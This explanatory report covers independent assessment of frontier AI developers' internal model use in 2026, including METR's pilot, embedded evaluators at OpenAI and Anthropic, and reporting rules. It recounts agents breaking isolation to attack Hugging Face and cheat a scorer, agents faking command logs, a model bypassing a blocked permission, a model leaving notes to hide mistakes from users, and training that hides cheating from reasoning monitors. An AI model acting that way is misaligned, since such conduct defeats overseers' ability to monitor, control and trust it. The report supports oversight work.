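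METR organised the evidence by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed). To assess means, it used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended tasks, which included trying to hack METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. METR compared the results with the companies' accounts of the work agents were already doing for them.

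METR's evidence on motive included incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, incidents from system cards, and cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. It also considered what behaviour the companies' training processes rewarded. Regulators may never hear of many such incidents, because the reporting rules in Europe and California mostly cover serious ones. An evaluator who sees incidents from several companies can tell whether a behaviour is peculiar to one model.

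METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made the deployment hard for the company to shut down.

METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June that the breadth of the evidence let it reach this conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. For risks from misaligned models, it considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising than assessments of one model at release. Work on a periodic assessment can also help with a later release. For example, OpenAI updated its questionnaire answers for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

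### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve or block the public report, which made METR more independent than in its earlier reviews. This independence was still not standard in October 2026, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

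But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and lists several limits. A company could leave at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not say that it had left. This probably made it easier for companies to agree to a new process, but a company with alarming results could also have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part.

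Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims without any note in the text. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's assurance that nothing essential to the conclusions is missing, and they can't tell where or how many smaller cuts were made. Anthropic had marked each cut in its reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more informative and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

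METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies, which influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. This was one reason for the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It runs on donations, so its income does not depend on pleasing the companies, but its work depends on the access they provide. A company can refuse to take part next time, and METR has no legal power to make it answer. If the law required companies to admit an assessor, the assessor would be under less pressure to please them, but would still need their staff to explain the systems.

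### How old the findings were

The assessment window closed on 16 March, and METR published the public report 64 days later. METR spent some of that time writing the private reports and agreeing on disclosures, which it could hardly have skipped. The companies continued to improve their models in the meantime.

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months, or 122 days. If the length of task that models can complete grows at this rate, its growth $g$ over $d$ days is:

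$$g = 2^{d/122} - 1$$

For 64 days, this gives about 0.44, or 44 per cent. A company whose best model could complete ten-hour tasks on 16 March would, on this trend, have a model that could complete tasks of more than 14 hours when the report appeared. The same formula gives the growth over other delays:

| Delay | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Update deadline proposed by Delaney and colleagues | 14 | 8% |
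| Mythos Preview, from internal use to announcement | 42 | 27% |
| METR's pilot, from the end of the window to publication | 64 | 44% |
| A reporting interval of 90 days | 90 | 67% |
| METR's pilot, from the start of the window to publication | 92 | 69% |

The trend is only a rough guide to what happened inside any one company. Models improve in jumps, so one company may have had nothing better by May while another had a much stronger model. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time were seven months, growth over 64 days would be about 23 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which makes any such calculation less certain.

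METR had found that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust. After a 44 per cent increase in task length, readers in May could not assume that this still held, though the increase does not make a rogue deployment 44 per cent more likely. METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

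Delays matter less for information that changes slowly, such as which decisions a company reserves for people. Waiting can also add evidence. A public report in March could not have included Anthropic's April disclosure that reward code had read the reasoning text of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 during training. The companies also received their private reports before the public one, so they could act on the findings before outsiders could.

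METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November but covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful after 16 weeks, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

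### What a regular report could contain

California's law doesn't specify which facts developers must include in their summaries about internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, written before METR published its pilot, Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions for developers to answer. The questions cover any model that does work affecting the company's research, development or infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They fall into four categories, and the table gives one question from each.

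| Category | Question for the developer | Use to outsiders | Cost to the developer | Suggested recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to those doing this work? | Shows how fast the company is automating AI research | Reveals strategy; may push competitors to speed up | Regulators, or third parties under confidentiality agreements; a general summary for the public |
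| Usage | Do models work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Indicates how far an accident could spread | May attract criticism from the public or regulators | Details for trusted third parties; a general summary for the public |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Shows whether the safeguards work under pressure; experts may find weaknesses | May help attackers; may reveal poor safety practices | Trusted third parties through secure channels; a redacted account for the public |
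| Governance | Roughly how many employees can use the models, and how senior are they? | Helps outsiders judge the risk of misuse by staff and the concentration of control | Reveals sensitive details of internal structure | Details for regulators and trusted third parties; a general summary for the public |

Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar division between recipients in 2024, but here a regulator or evaluator gets a detailed answer and the public gets a summary of it. An independent researcher would at least know from the summary which subjects the detailed version covers. Charnock and colleagues let developers decide for now exactly what goes in each version, so two companies could publish quite different amounts.

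A developer unwilling to answer everything could start with four questions that Charnock and colleagues consider especially useful and fairly cheap to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

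Answers to the last question can reveal a problem that a test of the finished model might miss. If AI agents write most changes to the training code and people check few of them, errors or sabotage could pass into the next model. The proportion of changes checked is a weak measure of the quality of the review, so Charnock and colleagues also ask how the review is done. They suggest that a future version could include the number of defects reviewers find, though developers might share those figures only with regulators.

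None of the 15 questions is directly about how the developer trained a model. The developer of Heron, the invented model, could answer them all without mentioning that reward code had read Heron's reasoning text. The closest question covers scores on tests of whether that text is faithful and easy to monitor, but those scores might not reveal the error. Delaney and colleagues' own list of evidence for internal-use reports comes closer, because it includes whether training methods have made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

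### When the next report is due

Internal models have no obvious reporting date, because engineers keep retraining them and connecting them to new tools. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark results after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This limits the work, since they have in mind benchmarks of software engineering and AI research, which take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They propose full reports every 90 days or after a significant change in internal use.

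The two triggers, a quarterly date and a significant change, make up for each other's weaknesses. A regulator can easily see that a quarterly report is missing, but the date may fall long after an important change. Reporting after each significant change is faster, but the developer decides what counts as significant, and staff may rush the reports if changes are frequent.

Delaney and colleagues turn this into three questions for the developer:

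1. **Is the system riskier than anything the company has released?** It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have come from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If not, the company owes only its usual reports.
2. **Does the last safety case still hold?** A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased, or a serious unforeseen incident has occurred, the company sends an update within 14 days. It can limit the update to the affected parts if the rest of the argument still holds.
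3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the company sends a quarterly report, which can be short if little has changed.

The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that together make a system much riskier. To make the reports more reliable, Delaney and colleagues ask developers to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain why they left out any recommended evidence. Details of how a developer guards against malicious employees would go to regulators in a separate confidential annex.

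The trigger for a report can determine whether regulators receive it before or after a model's release. Staff start using Heron on 28 June 2027. If reports were due every 90 days from then, the first would be due on 26 September, 34 days after the public release. The proposal by Delaney and colleagues would require an updated safety case by 12 July if Heron is riskier than any model the company has released. That update should mention the training error that engineers found on 14 June, so regulators would have this information six weeks before release instead of on release day.

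On 12 July, Heron bypasses a blocked permission. If this counts as a serious unforeseen incident, another update is due by 26 July, two weeks before outside evaluators start work. Under the 14-day limit, staff can still use Heron before regulators see the safety case. A regulator would need the case before 28 June to influence the decision to let staff use Heron.

Other proposals would make regular reports easier to compare or act on. Pistillo and colleagues, of the evaluator Apollo Research, want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force that would write a minimum reporting standard. Developers would tell the government how much computing power agents may use on experiments without human approval, and which decisions only people may make, such as starting a large training run. They would also report any case in which an agent made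 such a decision anyway. Independent assessors or officials would check the reports.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also favours quarterly reporting, partly because it matches California's default schedule. It proposes that developers publish a response to each assessment, stating which recommendations they accept, when they will carry them out, and why they reject the others. Three months later, readers could check whether the developers had done what they promised.

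Regular reports still need an outside check. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can examine its internal models. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. That argument applies better to outright lies than to vague answers, which may never be provably false. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's pilot as a way to verify such reports, since METR could test the models as well as read what the companies wrote.

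### The worry about competition

Telling outsiders about internal AI use could make the risks worse. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to models that do AI research, its competitors may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish only general or normalised figures and give sensitive ones to regulators or third parties bound by confidentiality. They consider the remaining danger minimal because transparency also improves outside oversight.

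Confidentiality is the stronger part of this reply. Competitors can't react to a figure they never see, although it could leak. Better oversight may justify some extra competition, but it reduces that competition only if somebody uses the information to slow the companies down.

Anthropic weighed a similar trade-off in November 2026, after METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the company's heavy redactions. He said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

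Anthropic thus let METR publish the rate of progress but withheld much of the explanation. Competitors can't learn any methods from the rate, but it may convince them that they are falling behind. It is also one of the facts a government would most need when deciding whether to intervene. Giving such figures to governments first would keep most of their value for that decision and limit the effect on competitors. But independent researchers could not check the figures or warn that officials had misread them.

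METR's decision not to compare companies in the pilot involved a similar trade-off. Without a ranking, no company could learn from the report that it was behind and needed to catch up. But they also had less reason to compete on safety, and the Stanford transparency index had shown in 2024 that some developers disclose much more when someone publishes their scores. A report could compare companies on safeguards and human review while leaving out their computing power and rate of progress.

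Competition is a weak reason for companies not to answer most of the questions that Charnock and colleagues ask. Knowing which uses of a model a company prohibits, or what its staff will do when an agent misbehaves, would not speed up a competitor much.

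## July to December 2026: outside assessors working inside the developers

In its pilot of early 2026, METR learned most of what it knew about companies' internal use of AI from the companies' own answers. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting outside researchers work in its offices, where they could read internal records and question the staff who understood them. In November it agreed to admit four organisations. Assessors inside a developer can hear about a training problem soon after engineers find it. How much they hear and can pass on depends on terms that developers and assessors spent much of the autumn negotiating.

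### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. During the tests, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked so they could cheat it.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They agreed on terms with the company on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how their reasoning changed and whether they hid what they were doing.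 OpenAI had requested one of the questions, which was whether the exercises themselves had contributed to the behaviour.

Under the agreed scope, the three did not examine some of the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but that was also out of scope. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The three studied only one incident, so their findings can neither support nor refute that allegation.

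The investigation was supposed to take two days. On their first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that helped on the message board without touching Hugging Face. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. In total, the researchers reviewed about 1,300 distinct transcripts, all with raw reasoning text, and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

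The outside assessors could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. A sample of 100 supports the first estimate only if nearly every message had a match. If all 100 did, the true share would be at least 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

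This is a stronger check than METR had for most of the assurances it took from developers in 2025. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the check would not have caught a company that removed messages and the matching transcripts together. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had faked the record of a command or its output. The researchers found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but could not rule out subtler cases.

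### Leaving the analysis to AI agents

The three researchers had six days to go through 1,300 transcripts, or about 72 per person per day, and the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. This was far more than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which people could only spot-check.

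Wijk and colleagues list three problems with this. The analysis agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and probably others that nobody has noticed yet. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the report's anecdotes too charitable or made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, responsible for about 5 per cent of the agents. The researchers did not see it lie in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

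According to the magazine Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote after publication that the analysis agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. But without the agents, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available. Findings that rest on simple counts, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than accounts of what agents were trying to do. With a longer stay, people could have read more of the passages that the main conclusions depend on.

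OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though it had agreed beforehand that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work. One marked redaction removed some context about how the company had trained and used the main model, which is design information a reader would want. An OpenAI researcher had mentioned that the company trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why so many agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but investigating this was out of scope.

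Besides the redactions, the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to Reuters, they also said that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced some of their judgement calls. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

METR and Redwood had another project at OpenAI that summer, with deeper access but less public reporting. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and the computers it issued to them had to stay in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages,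 while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time METR and Redwood had no right to disclose the redactions. They had found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

### What the companies promised in September

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded on 12 September by promising evaluators "employee-like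 access" at his company. That month, OpenAI also said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. An ordinary employee can usually read the company's chat channels and ask colleagues questions without the legal department's permission, but cannot open every file. An evaluator with a junior engineer's access might see less than one given a few well-chosen documents.

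Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. NPR points out a possible conflict of interest, because Accenture also has an arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two companies' press releases did not address this. Even if Faculty's staff are entirely honest, a harsh report on Claude would be awkward for a parent company that helps sell it. METR and SecureBio publish rules about money for this kind of problem, and Anthropic and Accenture could answer much of the criticism by publishing theirs.

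Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month: control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised, among other things, to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, whereas the state audit laws discussed earlier would make some form of audit compulsory. It is one page long, and the signatories did not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could satisfy it with much less than Amodei and Altman had offered earlier that month.

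### What METR asked for

By then, METR had described what investigators of an incident like the Hugging Face attack would need. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the main kinds of access, which the table compares with what Wijk and colleagues got in August.

| Access METR wants | What an investigator could do with it | What the Hugging Face investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Recreate similar situations and see whether the behaviour recurs | No access to the main model |
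| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff interviews | Learn how staff assembled the records and what is missing | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI classifiers run over the training data | Estimate how often similar behaviour occurred in training | Nothing, since training was out of scope |
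| Ablation tests, for the most thorough investigations | Remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

In October, METR proposed something broader, an alignment assessment that would not have to wait for a disaster. It would aim to identify the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. Assessors would survey many kinds of misaligned behaviour, draw on the developer's internal incidents (METR's example was the Hugging Face attack) and run their own experiments. Mother Jones reports that for these experiments METR wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

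Access to the training code for Heron, the invented model, could show whether the error that exposed reasoning text to reward code taught the model to stop cheating or only to stop writing about it. Tests of the finished model leave that question open. Assessors with the code and enough computing power could go back to a checkpoint from before the affected episodes, repeat the training with the error fixed, and give both versions the same 100 impossible tasks.

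Suppose each version cheats on eight tasks, and the repaired version mentions the cheating in its reasoning seven times and Heron only once. This would be good evidence that the error taught Heron not to mention cheating, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss most of its cheating. If Heron cheated on one task and mentioned it, the error would look much less harmful, though one case is too few to show much about how openly it reasons. Repeating a long training run would be expensive, so assessors would probably have to repeat only a short section of it or use a smaller model.

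### Who decides what to publish

While METR was asking for more access, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block a report by its first embedded evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "without editorial control". Even METR, a long-standing partner,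 published a review in October under an agreement that gave Anthropic a veto.

OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In June, METR had still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this would be an improvement if the contracts included it.

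The companies' main fear was that assessors working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee is less likely to mention an embarrassing problem with a company observer in the room, and a ban on working with two companies at once would make it hard to repeat METR's pilot, which examined four companies over the same month. Rules against sharing information between project teams, as with the "clean teams" used in company mergers, would protect secrets while hindering the assessors less.

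A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. The redacted training details in the Hugging Face report may be an example. Assessors have little leverage in these disputes because they need the developer's cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and set their extent.

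### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The two sides disagree about the reason, and neither has published evidence that would settle it.

The three gave their account on 8 October, in an open letter and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations,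 and he denied an implied accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter describes how he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, declined to discuss individual cases, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

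The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, partly in disappearing Signal messages, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI had reportedly started looking for a leak after a September article about a design in its Astra model that improves performance but makes the reasoning steps less visible to people. The three deny breaking any rules.

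A company is entitled to protect a new design from competitors, and it would be ordinary to dismiss staff who leak one. But a design that hides part of a model's reasoning also bears directly on safety, which is why METR's 2025 checklist includes a question about hidden reasoning. An OpenAI employee who knew the answer for Astra would have known something that was both a trade secret and a fact evaluators need.

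Whichever account is right, other employees now have reason to be careful with outsiders. Wijk and colleagues depended on staff who spoke openly, and a contract can't make people volunteer what they know. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling employees in writing what they may discuss with assessors and naming someone they can ask when unsure.

### The agreements of 16 November

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

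Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reproduces many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team size and questions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays more details of Apollo's access.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and would anyone notice? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | How good are OpenAI's post-training alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Can study of a model's internals help monitor and debug training runs? |
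| Material | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training runs with rewards and available reasoning text, monitoring records | Relevant checkpoints, training and test runs, and misalignment monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, safety-case documents | Model internals; "deep access" to internal models and systems |
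| Duration | Four months, six people | Not known | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not known |
| Staff it can question | Chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Not known | Approved by OpenAI in advance | Not known |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Not known | No public results about internal-only models | Not known |
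| Publication | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | Not known | Results on public models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside assessors' team, according to Mother Jones.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. This matters because the worst behaviour may be something nobody at OpenAI thought to look for. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreement on its scope.

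Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some reason to doubt that all four are true, because OpenAI had already published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes for later versions of itself with instructions to hide mistakes from users.

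Transluce's restriction covers the models that outsiders know least about. Transluce may find that OpenAI's tests work badly on a model in internal use, but the public would learn this only if OpenAI released the model or published the result itself. Goodfire's work is harder to call an outside assessment because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer.

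### How Apollo's rule on attestations works

Apollo cannot publish something merely because an employee said it. An attestation from OpenAI, a formal statement that the fact is true, is one of two ways to get such information into a report. The rule works like this:

1. An employee tells Apollo something relevant. If OpenAI has not already approved that person for such conversations, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the discussion becomes substantive.
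2. Apollo can look for proof of its own in the code, data and test results open to it. If it finds enough, it can publish the finding, though OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence.
3. Otherwise, Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to the fact.
4. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can publish the information.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave the information out. It can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

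Suppose assessors are working inside Heron's developer under this rule, and an engineer tells them on 15 June that reward code could read the reasoning text. If their access covers that training run, they can confirm this in the code within days, well before staff start using Heron on 28 June. If the run is outside the agreed scope, they need an attestation from the developer. If the developer declines, the assessors might write that they asked about the training rewards, got no attestation, and therefore give little weight to clean reasoning text. Readers would then know not to rely on the evidence the error had spoiled, even though they would not know about the error itself.

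This is clearly better for readers than METR's 2025 checklists, whose answers METR could not publish. A refusal now has consequences for the developer. The rule also protects OpenAI from a report based on rumour, since employees can be mistaken about work they did not do.

It is worse for the employee, because only a few people may know about a particular error, and the request for an attestation could reveal who talked. After the October dismissals, some staff might decide to say nothing, and the assessors would not know what to ask for. The list of approved employees helps a little, because people on it know that the company wants them to talk.

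### Is this employee-like access?

Critics immediately said that the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained about their narrow scope. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and only to approved ones, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

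Mowshowitz objects that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers such checking an embedded evaluator's main job, and it was the first task Amodei had named for evaluators at Anthropic. Balesni recalled asking colleagues, in his last week at OpenAI, why the company was haggling with assessors over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

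Apollo does not describe the pilot as fully independent. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including all relevant data, logs and documents, even those a developer would prefer to hide. The report also cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says outsiders need training data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

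OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires little.

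Judging by the terms, the critics are right about the promise. Assessors get selected models, approved contacts and no access to Slack, which is less than an employee has. The lack of Slack access may be the most serious omission. Engineers who find a fault in a training run will probably mention it to each other long before anyone records it formally, and an assessor who can read only formal records would have to guess that the fault exists. Access to all of the company's messages would expose private conversations and unrelated trade secrets, but a search limited to the channels about one training run would avoid most of that.

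The agreements still give outsiders access that pre-release evaluators seldom get. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the rewards used in training, and METR can look for misbehaviour in the training run itself, neither of which an evaluator could do with ten days' access to Heron's final checkpoint.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo would struggle to tell why something was withheld, since it could not inspect the material. To protect itself, it has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". By 4 December, it was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might leave it unable to determine whether models can act against users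 or whether safeguards would catch them, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may have been referring to the terms of 16 November rather than to a later cut.

### Perplexity figures and the first reports

After signing the agreements, OpenAI released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz calls "an excellent sign". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

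$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared at position $i$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. The loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4 is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

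The meaning of a series of such figures depends on the text. If it is ordinary writing that the models never saw in training, a sudden fall would suggest an unusually large jump in ability, which METR tried to check for using Anthropic's secret estimate of effective compute. If the text is a model's reasoning and an older model predicts it, a rise would suggest that the reasoning is drifting away from normal language and may be getting harder to monitor. In either case, readers can compare the figures only if OpenAI used the same text and divided it into tokens in the same way each time.

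Results from the four assessors will take longer. If Transluce started on the day of the announcement, its six weeks end on 28 December. Apollo has not given a start date, but four months from the announcement would end in mid-March 2027. AI developers now release important models every few weeks, so OpenAI may well have replaced the models Apollo examines by the time Apollo's second report appears. OpenAI's staff can act on Apollo's findings during the work, but outside readers have to wait for the reports.
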